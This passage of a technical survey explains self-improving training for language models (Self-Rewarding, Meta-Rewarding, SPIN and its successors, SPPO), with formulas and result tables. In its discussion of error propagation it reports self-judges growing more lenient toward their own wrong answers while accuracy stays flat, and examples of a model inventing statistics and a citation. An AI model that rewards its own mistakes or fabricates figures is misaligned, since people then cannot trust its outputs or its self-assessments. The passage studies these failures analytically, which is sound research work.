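3. Have the same model score each answer three times, and average the scores.
4. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drop the prompt if they tie.
5. Train the model on the pairs with DPO. The result is the starting model for the next round.

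The judging prompt tells the model to add up points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. A model trained without judging examples agreed with human raters on 65.1% of pairs when it used this prompt, but on only 26.6% when it used a prompt that asked it to choose among descriptions of five quality levels.

Without the judging examples, the model still improved, but much less. It often failed to follow the scoring format and gave most answers a 4, which left few pairs with different scores. It produced 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 with the examples.

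The self-rewarding loop relied on two other models. To save time, a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the prompts in the main experiments. Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints to help decide when to stop training.

### Results for Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues count the model fine-tuned on the seed examples as iteration 1, so their three iterations include two rounds of training on self-judged pairs. The baseline in the table was trained on only the 3,200 instruction examples.

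| Measure | Baseline | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length, characters | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, all categories | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, maths, coding and reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Agreement with human raters on pairs | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
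| Prompts with every answer ranked correctly | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long. The win rates aren't adjusted for length, so the longer answers could explain a good part of the gain. Yuan and colleagues also did their own blind comparison of answers to 50 instructions and found the same order of improvement. That check is small, and length may have influenced it too.

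The model did not improve on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logic questions. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between iterations 1 and 3. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) proposes improving mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution separately.

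There is modest evidence that the model's judging improved. The seed examples raised its agreement with human raters from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two self-judged rounds added another three points. The test used answers written by people, so it doesn't show whether the model got better at judging its own answers.

### Why judging may be easier than writing

Self-judging can only help if the model picks out its own better answers more often than chance. Suppose the model makes two attempts at a question, each with a 50% chance of being correct. Both are right a quarter of the time, and exactly one is right half of the time. If the model picks the right answer in 80% of those mixed cases, its picks are correct 65% of the time, so training on them can make it more accurate. If it picks at random, the figure stays at 50% and the pairs contain no information about correctness.

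*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as positive when picking one of several answers is more accurate than generating a single answer. The gap also has an upper limit. *Mind the Gap* (2024) points out that a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and that its remaining mistakes are probably subtle.

A model can plausibly tell which of two travel plans is better more easily than it can write a good one, but this is not guaranteed. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that models are often no better at telling their own good answers from bad ones than at writing a good answer. It also describes a blind spot in which a model can correct an error in a user's text but misses the same error in its own output. This is a particular problem when all the training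 labels come from a model reading its own output.

### Best and worst answers converge

Even an accurate judge needs answers that differ. After some rounds of training, the model's worst answer to a prompt may be nearly as good as its best. The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

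At the start of each round $\rho=0$, so every pair has the same weight and the size of the update depends on the bracketed difference. If the winner and loser are almost the same text, its two terms nearly cancel.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this convergence in Llama 3.1 8B. Over four rounds, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the winning and losing answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar. The plain AlpacaEval win rate kept rising, but more slowly in later rounds, from 6.0% before self-rewarding to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. The Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores peaked in the third round.

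Their remedy is to use old answers as losers. The current model scores answers from the original SFT model alongside its own, and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the loser. A second step trains a temporary model on these pairs and uses its best answer as the winner if that answer scores higher. Each round trains two models, so the researchers compared two rounds of their method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. Their method had a plain win rate of 29.4%, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding, and an LC win rate of 27.9%, against 19.9%. Four rounds with only the first step gave 29.1% and 25.7%, so the old losers account for most of the gain. With Llama 3.1 70B, the plain win rate rose by less than one point and the LC win rate by three.

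This result complicates the case for fresh data. The old rejected answers are off-policy and contain mistakes that the model may no longer make. They still helped, probably because a clear contrast between the chosen and rejected answers mattered more than how recent the rejected answers were.

The number of usable pairs doesn't necessarily fall as training goes on, so it is a poor measure of convergence. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), Mistral-7B judged answers to 5,000 prompts per round and produced 3,696, 3,588 and 3,646 pairs over three rounds.

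Two answers can also be equally good but worded very differently. The bracket is then not small at all, and the model takes a full-sized step in a direction that is close to random. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) address this case in *CREAM*, after finding that the gains of models with around seven billion parameters could fade after several rounds. Their method has both the current model and the previous round's model rank the answers. It then uses the rate of agreement between the rankings, $C$, to soften the labels:

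$$\mathcal{L} = -C\log\sigma(\beta\rho) - (1-C)\log\sigma(-\beta\rho)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\rho)=C$. With $C=1$ it is ordinary DPO, with $C=0.8$ it has a finite target, as IPO does, and with $C=0.5$ it pulls the policy back to the reference model. The loss protects against random judging errors but does little about a bias that both versions of the model share, because both will rank the wrong answer higher.

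### Meta-Rewarding: training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues' loop trains the model only on answers, so any improvement in judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares its own judgments.

The model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each answer 11 times. For each prompt, the method picks the answer whose scores vary most and has the meta-judge compare the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders. The best and worst judgments form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs and the usual pairs of answers. To limit length, the method picks the shortest of the answers with scores close to the top as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring answers as the loser.

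Llama-3-8B-Instruct's LC win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% after four rounds, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding with the same length control. Average answer length stayed at about 2,000 characters, so the gain doesn't depend on longer answers. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

It is less clear that better judging caused the advantage. On 170 pairs of answers from the starting model, the final meta-rewarded judge agreed with GPT-4 57% of the time and the self-rewarded one 53%. With so few pairs, the gap could easily be chance, and both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also measured agreement with GPT-4 on the pairs that each judge would have chosen for training, the best and worst of seven answers. Agreement was higher because these answers differed more in quality, but the two judges were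 practically equal at 64.5% and 64.4%.

Training the judge also made its scores drift upward. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge initially preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98% of the time. As a result, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, which left little room to tell good answers apart. The meta-judge also became much more likely to prefer whichever judgment came first. The last two rounds trained the model only on answers.

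### When the model's errors enter its training data

When the judge rewards a mistake, training makes that mistake more common, and the newly trained model becomes the next judge. Whether repeated rounds reduce errors or add to them depends on how reliable the first judge is.

A theoretical result by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, might seem reassuring. They prove that, under certain conditions, the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Their self-reward is the model's own log-probability, $r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, instead of a score from a judging prompt. With the previous round's model as the reference, the formula for the best policy becomes

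$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Two answers at 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%, then to 84% and 16%, whichever answer is correct. The theorem explains how a model can become consistent and confident. It defines failure as the model giving its own top answer a probability of one half or less, so it doesn't show that this answer is any good.

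In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, then trained it on the resulting pairs with DPO. The answer format prevented the model from reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, using the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's acceptance rate was not inflated.

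The set-up is artificial, since nobody would normally stop a model from reasoning about mathematics. A more accurate model also gives the judge fewer wrong answers to accept by mistake. When the model could reason and was about 84% accurate at the start, the final gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy was nine percentage points.

The order in which the judge worked also made a large difference. When Zhou told it to recompute the solution while looking at the proposed answer, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers, compared with 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. Answering first works for problems with a single checkable answer, but it is hard to see how it would work for an essay.

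Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, looked for the level of reliability at which self-rewarding training turns from helpful to harmful. They trained four models to give safe answers, with GPT-5 as the standard for safety. After three rounds, Llama-3.2-3B's share of safe answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. The three stronger models improved, with Llama-3.1-8B rising from 89.9% to 92.2%.

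The two Llama models started with similar answers but differed in how well they judged them. The 8B model's verdicts on its own answers matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and the 3B model's matched 71.8% of the time. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers flipped some of the 8B model's correct verdicts. With initial agreement at 80.6%, three rounds of training barely changed the share of safe answers. At 72.1%, training lowered that share by 13 points, and at 17%, only 11.6% of the final answers were safe. Correcting some of the mistaken verdicts instead raised the final share to 95.6%. For the 3B model, the turning point was at about 75% to 77% agreement, so no single threshold applies to every model.

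### Self-judging compared with an outside judge

Self-judging doesn't require a second model or access to a stronger one. It can still take a lot of compute, since Meta-Rewarding generates 77 judgments per prompt. The main disadvantage is that nothing outside the loop corrects errors.

Direct comparisons between a model's own labels and an outside judge's have given mixed results. Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 8B's own verdicts with those of AutoJ, a model built for judging. The six-billion-parameter AutoJ gave about the same results as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version gave clearly better ones. But when Wu, Yuan and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, the LC win rate after one round was 24.6%, against 27.9% with Meta-Rewarding. They suspected that Starling was biased towards long answers.

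Developers can also keep a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, which separates judging from training without adding a new source of knowledge. Zhu and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B. In the run with 72.1% initial agreement, the frozen and self-updating judges shared the first round. Over the next two rounds, the share of safe answers fell by another 12.8 points with the self-updating judge but only 0.1 with the frozen one, so most of the later damage in this run came from the judge getting worse. With no added errors, the self-updating judge finished only 0.7 points ahead, at 92.2% against 91.5%.

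A small number of outside labels can show whether the judge is still reliable. With only 32 reference labels, Zhu and colleagues estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers correctly after three rounds. The estimates had a standard deviation of three to four points, which was enough to distinguish an ordinary run, at 91% agreement, from one at 74% in which they deliberately chose prompts the model judged badly.

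## SPIN: the model learns to prefer reference answers to its own

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) uses no judge, so it avoids the problem of an unreliable one. It reuses the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset and, for every prompt, treats the dataset's answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) presented the method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* as a way to keep improving a model when more SFT on the same data no longer helps.

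The SPIN paper reports that a model still wrote worse answers after SFT than the ones it had trained on. When asked how most commuters in Southampton travel, the starting model replied that 55% drive, 23% take public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures it had probably made up. The dataset's answer gives no percentages and names buses as historically the most popular choice. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer also described the city's transport without percentages.

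### Two versions of one model

In each round the previous model $\pi_t$, called the opponent, writes an answer $y'$ to every prompt in the dataset. The model in training, called the main player, learns to tell the dataset's answer $y$ from $y'$. Chen and colleagues first write the main player as a function $f(x,y)$ that should be high for the dataset's answers and low for the opponent's. Training minimises

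$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big]$$

The next opponent should write answers that $f$ mistakes for the dataset's, without moving too far from the current one. It therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

This is the RLHF objective with $f$ as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the reference model, so the same steps as for DPO turn $f$ into $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_t)$, apart from a constant that cancels. Putting this into the main player's loss gives

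$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=-\log\sigma(\lambda\rho),\qquad \rho=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}$$

The SPIN loss is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, the previous round's model as the reference, and the dataset's answer always as the preferred one. The same model is both player and opponent, because the policy that learns to recognise the dataset's answers in one round becomes the opponent in the next.

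Chen and colleagues took the idea of self-play from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, but the analogy is loose. The rules of Go determine the winner, so a program that beats its earlier version has become better at Go. SPIN always counts the dataset's answer as the winner, even when the model's answer is just as good. In a spreadsheet example from *FormulaSPIN* (2026), the dataset has `SUM(A1:A5)` and the model writes `A1+A2+A3+A4+A5`. SPIN treats the model's formula as a mistake, although both give the same result. *FormulaSPIN* runs the formulas to separate real errors from differences in style, which is possible only where a program can check the answer.

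### When training stops

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues describes when SPIN stops learning. It assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly. If $\pi_t$ already equals $p_{\text{data}}$, leaving the model unchanged minimises the loss for any $\lambda$. If the two differ, another policy has a lower loss for some value of $\lambda$, so training continues.

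The first half follows from symmetry. When $\pi_t=p_{\text{data}}$, both answers in a pair come from the same distribution, so each pair is equally likely in either order. Swapping the answers changes the sign of $\rho$. Because the loss is convex, its average at $\lambda\rho$ and $-\lambda\rho$ is at least its value at zero, which is the unchanged model's loss. For the second half, Chen and colleagues evaluate the loss of a policy equal to $p_{\text{data}}$ as $\lambda$ increases from zero. The loss initially falls at a rate proportional to $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|\pi_t)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|p_{\text{data}})$, which is positive whenever the distributions differ.

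A second theorem describes where one round of training leads if it reaches the minimum of the loss. Take any two answers $a$ and $b$ to a prompt. The pair has $a$ as the dataset's answer with probability proportional to $p_{\text{data}}(a)\,\pi_t(b)$, and $b$ as the dataset's answer with probability proportional to $\pi_t(a)\,p_{\text{data}}(b)$. The logistic loss is lowest when $\lambda\rho$ equals the logarithm of the ratio between these two quantities. That condition holds for all pairs at once if

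$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the data and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 under the model. The result of one exact update depends heavily on $\lambda$.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model before the update | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
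| After, $\lambda=5$ | 0.461 | 0.359 | 0.180 |
| After, $\lambda=2$ | 0.555 | 0.297 | 0.148 |
| After, $\lambda=1$ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| After, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.891 | 0.073 | 0.036 |
| After, $\lambda=0.1$ | over 0.9999 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |

With $\lambda=1$ the model matches the data in a single round. Apart from a constant, each update multiplies the difference between the model's log-probabilities and the data's by $1-1/\lambda$, so values above 1 move the model only part of the way and values below 1 overshoot. With $\lambda=2$ the difference halves every round. With $\lambda=0.5$ it keeps its size and changes sign, so a second update takes the model from 0.891, 0.073 and 0.036 back to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. When $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the swings grow every round.

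Chen and colleagues used $\lambda=0.1$ in their first three rounds. At that value, exact updates would make the difference nine times larger each round, so the theorem can't explain why those rounds worked. They probably worked because training stopped well short of the minimum, after two passes through the data at a low learning rate. For the fourth and last round, Chen and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 5.0, in line with their advice to increase it as the model approaches the data.

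Another gap between the theorem and practice is that the dataset has only one answer per prompt. The model will almost never produce that exact text, so the dataset's answer wins every comparison in which it appears. The loss then keeps falling as $\rho$ grows, which is the weakness of DPO that IPO was designed to fix.

Ordinary SFT has the same optimum, since its loss is also lowest when the policy equals the data distribution. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect SPIN to end up better than SFT, and the support for SPIN comes from experiments.

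### Results on Zephyr-7B

The starting model was zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 chat dialogues. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from the same set and used only the first turn of each dialogue. From the second round on, they trained on both the new pairs and the previous round's, 100,000 in all.

The main measure was the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models, which averaged six tests. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MMLU tests knowledge of school and university subjects. ARC tests science, HellaSwag and Winogrande test common sense, and GSM8K tests mathematics.

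| Model | Leaderboard average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 43.73 | 26.76 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.23 | 44.39 | 25.85 | 57.89 | – |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs | 61.31 | 55.19 | 33.43 | 58.52 | – |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 49.18 | 35.10 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 55.17 | 35.78 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 54.91 | 38.06 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
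| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 54.90 | 38.97 | 59.99 | – |

The average rose by five points, but TruthfulQA and GSM8K account for more than three quarters of the gain. MMLU and Winogrande fell slightly. Apart from MT-Bench, these tests mostly consist of questions with a single right answer, so they are weak evidence of whether people would prefer the new model's replies.

The gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was reaching its limit. But they had also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ fiftyfold for the final round, which would have made the later gains smaller anyway.

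The SPIN paper tested whether new rounds were necessary by training on the first round's pairs for more epochs. The score levelled off after about two epochs and stayed below the second round's. This suggests that generating new answers helps, though the second round also had twice as many pairs and a newer reference model.

The DPO model in the table started from the same checkpoint and trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. SPIN came close to it after one round and passed it after the second. The two methods also complement each other. Running DPO on the same 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs after the fourth round of SPIN raised the average score. The paper reports the new average as 64.05, but the six scores it lists average 64.74.

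### Who wrote the "human" answers

Chen and colleagues describe SPIN as turning a weak model into a strong one without help from people or from more advanced models such as GPT-4. They call the dataset's answers human-annotated and describe the game's main player as distinguishing human answers from generated ones. Yet they also say that UltraChat's dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo models. The dataset's reply about Southampton opens with "I don't have access to current data", a phrase you would expect from a chatbot.

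A stronger model therefore wrote all the winning answers in these experiments. A narrower version of the claim still holds, because SPIN needed nothing beyond the dataset already used for SFT. But in the comparison with DPO, both methods learned from OpenAI's models, SPIN from their answers and DPO from their ratings. Since all the training runs used UltraChat, it is unclear how well SPIN would work with human-written answers.

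A model can also learn to resemble the target answers without learning to be right. Another prompt asked how economic growth in the town of Horsham compares with that of nearby towns. The dataset's answer gives no figures and refers the user to official statistics. By the third round, SPIN's answer began with a similar disclaimer but then gave growth forecasts of 2.3% for Horsham and 2.8% for south-east England, which it attributed to a 2019 report by PwC.

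### Why later rounds can make the model worse

Other groups that reran SPIN mostly found smaller gains, and in several cases the model got worse after the third round. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, attribute this to SPIN's loss function. If the model's answer is identical to the dataset's, $\rho$ is zero whatever the policy does, so the policy learns nothing from the pair.

A pair with no effect is harmless in itself, but pairs of different texts that are equally good, as in self-rewarding training, are probably more harmful.

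Another weakness of the loss is that it depends only on the difference between two changes in log-probability. If the log-probability of the dataset's answer falls by 5 and that of the model's own answer falls by 20, $\rho$ rises by 15 and the loss falls, although the model has become less likely to write the answer it is supposed to imitate. *IRIS* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in the first round of SPIN on Zephyr-7B, where the probability of the dataset's answers fell and that of the model's own answers fell faster.

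SPACE replaces the comparison with two separate classification problems. Writing $r(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$ and using equal numbers of dataset and model answers, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(y)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-r(y')\big)$$

Lowering the probability of the dataset's answer now always increases the first term. A larger drop for the other answer offsets this less and less as the second term levels off. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps SPIN's comparison but gives a dataset answer extra weight once its probability has dropped. It also uses answers from the last three versions of the model, so that the peculiarities of a single version matter less.

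Their rerun of SPIN on Qwen2.5-1.5B showed a smaller improvement than the original experiments. Four rounds raised the average on the six leaderboard tests from 56.28 to 57.61, while DPO reached 58.55. On the harder tests in the leaderboard's second version, SPIN peaked at 14.34 in the third round, and DPO scored 13.50.

### SPIN as adversarial imitation learning

In robotics, imitation learning trains a machine to copy an expert's demonstrations. Adversarial imitation learning also trains a reward function to score the expert's behaviour above the learner's, while the learner changes its behaviour to earn a higher score. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that SPIN fits this description, with the dataset as the expert and $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ as the reward. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*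 (2026) also describes SPIN as adversarial imitation that produces a policy as good as the demonstrations.

In general form, the two players solve

$$\max_r\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\psi(r)$$

where $\psi$ penalises some reward functions more than others. The choice of $\psi$, together with the shape of the loss, determines which measure of distance between the policy and the data the game reduces. For SPIN with the logistic loss, Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that

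$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})\le\Big(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

as long as $\lambda\ge1$ and each round reaches its optimum. Chen and colleagues' setting of 0.1 lies outside that range.

The imitation view also shows that SPIN puts no limit on the size of the reward. If the dataset contains an answer that the model almost never writes, the optimal reward for that answer approaches infinity. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured gradients of around 10,000 at the start of SPIN training, which soon fell to around 0.0001.

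Their alternative, SPIF, penalises the square of the reward, which corresponds to a measure of distance called the $\chi^2$ divergence. The best reward is then

$$r^*(x,y)=\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)}$$

and can never leave the range from $-1/c$ to $1/c$. In practice SPIF is a regression. It pulls $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ towards $1/c$ for the dataset's answers and towards $-1/c$ for the model's own, with an extra penalty for large changes in log-probability.

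The gradients stayed between about 10 and 100. The small $\beta$ and the extra penalty probably do more than the bounded target to keep training steady. With the published settings of $\beta=0.001$ and $c=2$, a dataset answer reaches its target only when its log-probability has risen by 500. In a 256-token answer, each token would have to become about seven times as probable, which is impossible for any token whose probability is already above one in seven.

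Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 50,000 UltraChat examples. The table shows average scores on ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande, with three rounds for each self-play method. It also shows GSM8K scores for two of the models.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B | GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | GSM8K, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.24 | 63.16 | 72.91 | 84.91 | 33.36 |
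| SFT | 64.88 | 64.30 | 73.29 | 85.67 | 36.94 |
| SPIN | 64.78 | 64.47 | 73.35 | 86.31 | 39.13 |
| SPACE | 65.70 | 64.81 | 73.62 | 87.24 | 39.52 |
| SPIF | 66.67 | 65.53 | 74.02 | 88.55 | 40.44 |

SPIN's average score on the four tests was within 0.2 points of plain SFT's for every model, although SPIN did better in mathematics. SPIF's average was 0.7 to 1.9 points higher than SPIN's. The scores are averaged over five random seeds, so the order is probably not due to chance, but most of the differences are small.

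### IRIS: changing the measure of distance during training

Liao and colleagues argue that no single measure of distance suits the whole of training. Strong emphasis on a few informative answers helps while the model is far from the data, and more even weights are better once it is close. Their method, IRIS, uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order $\alpha$ that includes the KL divergence at $\alpha=1$ and is closely related to the $\chi^2$ divergence at $\alpha=2$. With $r$ defined as for SPACE, the loss for a prompt is

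$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRIS}}=-\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[e^{(\alpha-1)r(y)}\big]+\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[e^{\alpha r(y')}\big]$$

The first term rewards the policy for making the dataset's answers more probable, and the second penalises it for making its own earlier answers more probable. In the gradient, each dataset answer has a weight proportional to $e^{(\alpha-1)r}$ and each model answer a weight proportional to $e^{\alpha r}$. A model answer that has become twice as probable therefore has eight times the weight of one whose probability has not changed at $\alpha=3$, and twice the weight at $\alpha=1$.

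As $\alpha$ falls towards 1, IRIS approaches plain SFT. The first term becomes the ordinary SFT loss plus a constant, and the second becomes the logarithm of the policy's total probability, which is zero because that probability is 1.

The method sets $\alpha$ to 1 plus half the average gap in $r$ between the dataset's answers and the model's, and keeps it between 0.5 and 3. Liao and colleagues write that they measure this gap at the start of each round, when the policy and its opponent are the same model. The gap should therefore be zero and $\alpha$ should be 1. But the values they report for Zephyr-7B fall from 3.0 in the first round to 0.7 in the fifth, so their code presumably measures the gap at some other time.

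They tested five rounds of each self-play method on 50,000 prompts and compared them with SFT on all 200,000 examples. T-SPIN, another variant, adds answers from older versions of the model to each pair. The table gives each method's best average over ten tests.

| Method | Zephyr-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.35 | 50.19 |
| SFT on 200,000 examples | 41.99 | 52.19 |
| SPIN | 41.17 | 53.88 |
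| SPACE | 42.40 | 54.52 |
| SPIF | 42.40 | 54.21 |
| T-SPIN | 43.56 | 55.73 |
| IRIS | 44.57 | 56.18 |

IRIS improved in every round on both models, while SPIN peaked in the third round and then declined. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1.5, IRIS scored 43.14 on Zephyr-7B, so about 2.0 points of its lead over SPIN on that model came from the new loss and 1.4 from adapting $\alpha$. More than 40% of its lead over SFT came from one test, IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions.

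Liao and colleagues write that all the self-play methods beat SFT, but SPIN did not beat it on Zephyr-7B. SPIN had only a quarter of the data, but the result still conflicts with the original experiments, in which more SFT made the model worse. Both groups apparently started from the same checkpoint, with GSM8K scores of about 26. After more SFT on the same dataset, Chen and colleagues measured 25.85 and Liao and colleagues 41.06. The two groups must have trained or tested their models differently, and SPIN's apparent advantage over SFT depends on which group's SFT baseline one trusts.

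SPIF beat SPACE on all three models in its developers' tests, but in Liao and colleagues' tests it tied with SPACE on Zephyr-7B and lost to it on Qwen2.5-3B. All four papers that propose a successor to SPIN for general chat data rank their own method first, so the exact order of the methods deserves little confidence.

### The ceiling set by the data

SPIN, SPACE, SPIF and IRIS all train the model toward a fixed set of answers. If training works perfectly, the model ends up writing like whoever wrote the dataset. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how good the model can get, and they suggest changing the target during training as one way past the limit.

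A model can stop improving before it reaches that ceiling. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran SPIF for six rounds on Qwen3-4B and saw little progress after the third, which they take as support for the imitation view. But in Liao and colleagues' tests on Zephyr-7B, SPIN stopped improving at 41.17, while IRIS reached 44.57 with the same prompts and target answers. SPIN must have stalled for a reason other than the ceiling, such as the weaknesses of its loss.

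The ceiling matters more as models improve. UltraChat's answers come from OpenAI models of 2023 and were a good target for Zephyr-7B. They may be no better than a newer model's own answers, and if they are worse, SPIN would train the model to prefer them anyway. The results on Qwen3 are consistent with this, since SPIN raised the four-test average by 1.5 points for the 4B model but only 0.4 for the 14B one.

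## SPPO: raising each answer's win rate against the current model

SPIN cannot train a model to write better answers than those in its dataset. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) avoids this limit by not using the dataset's answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge compares them, and training makes each answer more or less probable depending on how often it wins. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), three of whom had also worked on SPIN, introduced the method in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. SPPO is limited by its judge instead, because the model can only learn differences that the judge detects.

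### The preference game

Let $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ be the probability that the judge prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. An answer ties with itself, so $P(y\succ y\mid x)=\tfrac12$. The win rate of an answer against a policy is its average over the answers that the policy might write:

$$P(y\succ\pi\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

Averaging again over $y\sim\pi$ and over prompts gives $P(\pi\succ\pi')$, the win rate of one policy against another. In the preference game, two policies answer the same prompt and each tries to have its answer preferred. One side's win rate is always one minus the other's. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy

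$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent. Every policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so no policy can guarantee more than half, and the equilibrium policy guarantees exactly that. The guarantee depends on the judge. A policy that no other policy beats according to a small preference model may still lose to many others according to people.

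### Why one score per answer is not enough

Suppose three raters rank three answers. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Scores that matched these majorities would have to satisfy $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$, which is impossible. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison, although one answer in each pair wins 67% of the time.

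Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, found the same thing in practice. On data with cyclic preferences, Bradley-Terry reward models did no better than guessing, while a model that represents each answer as a vector instead of a single number was almost always right.

The preference game still has a solution here, which is to write each answer a third of the time. That policy wins half its comparisons against any opponent, while a policy that always writes answer A loses to C two times in three.

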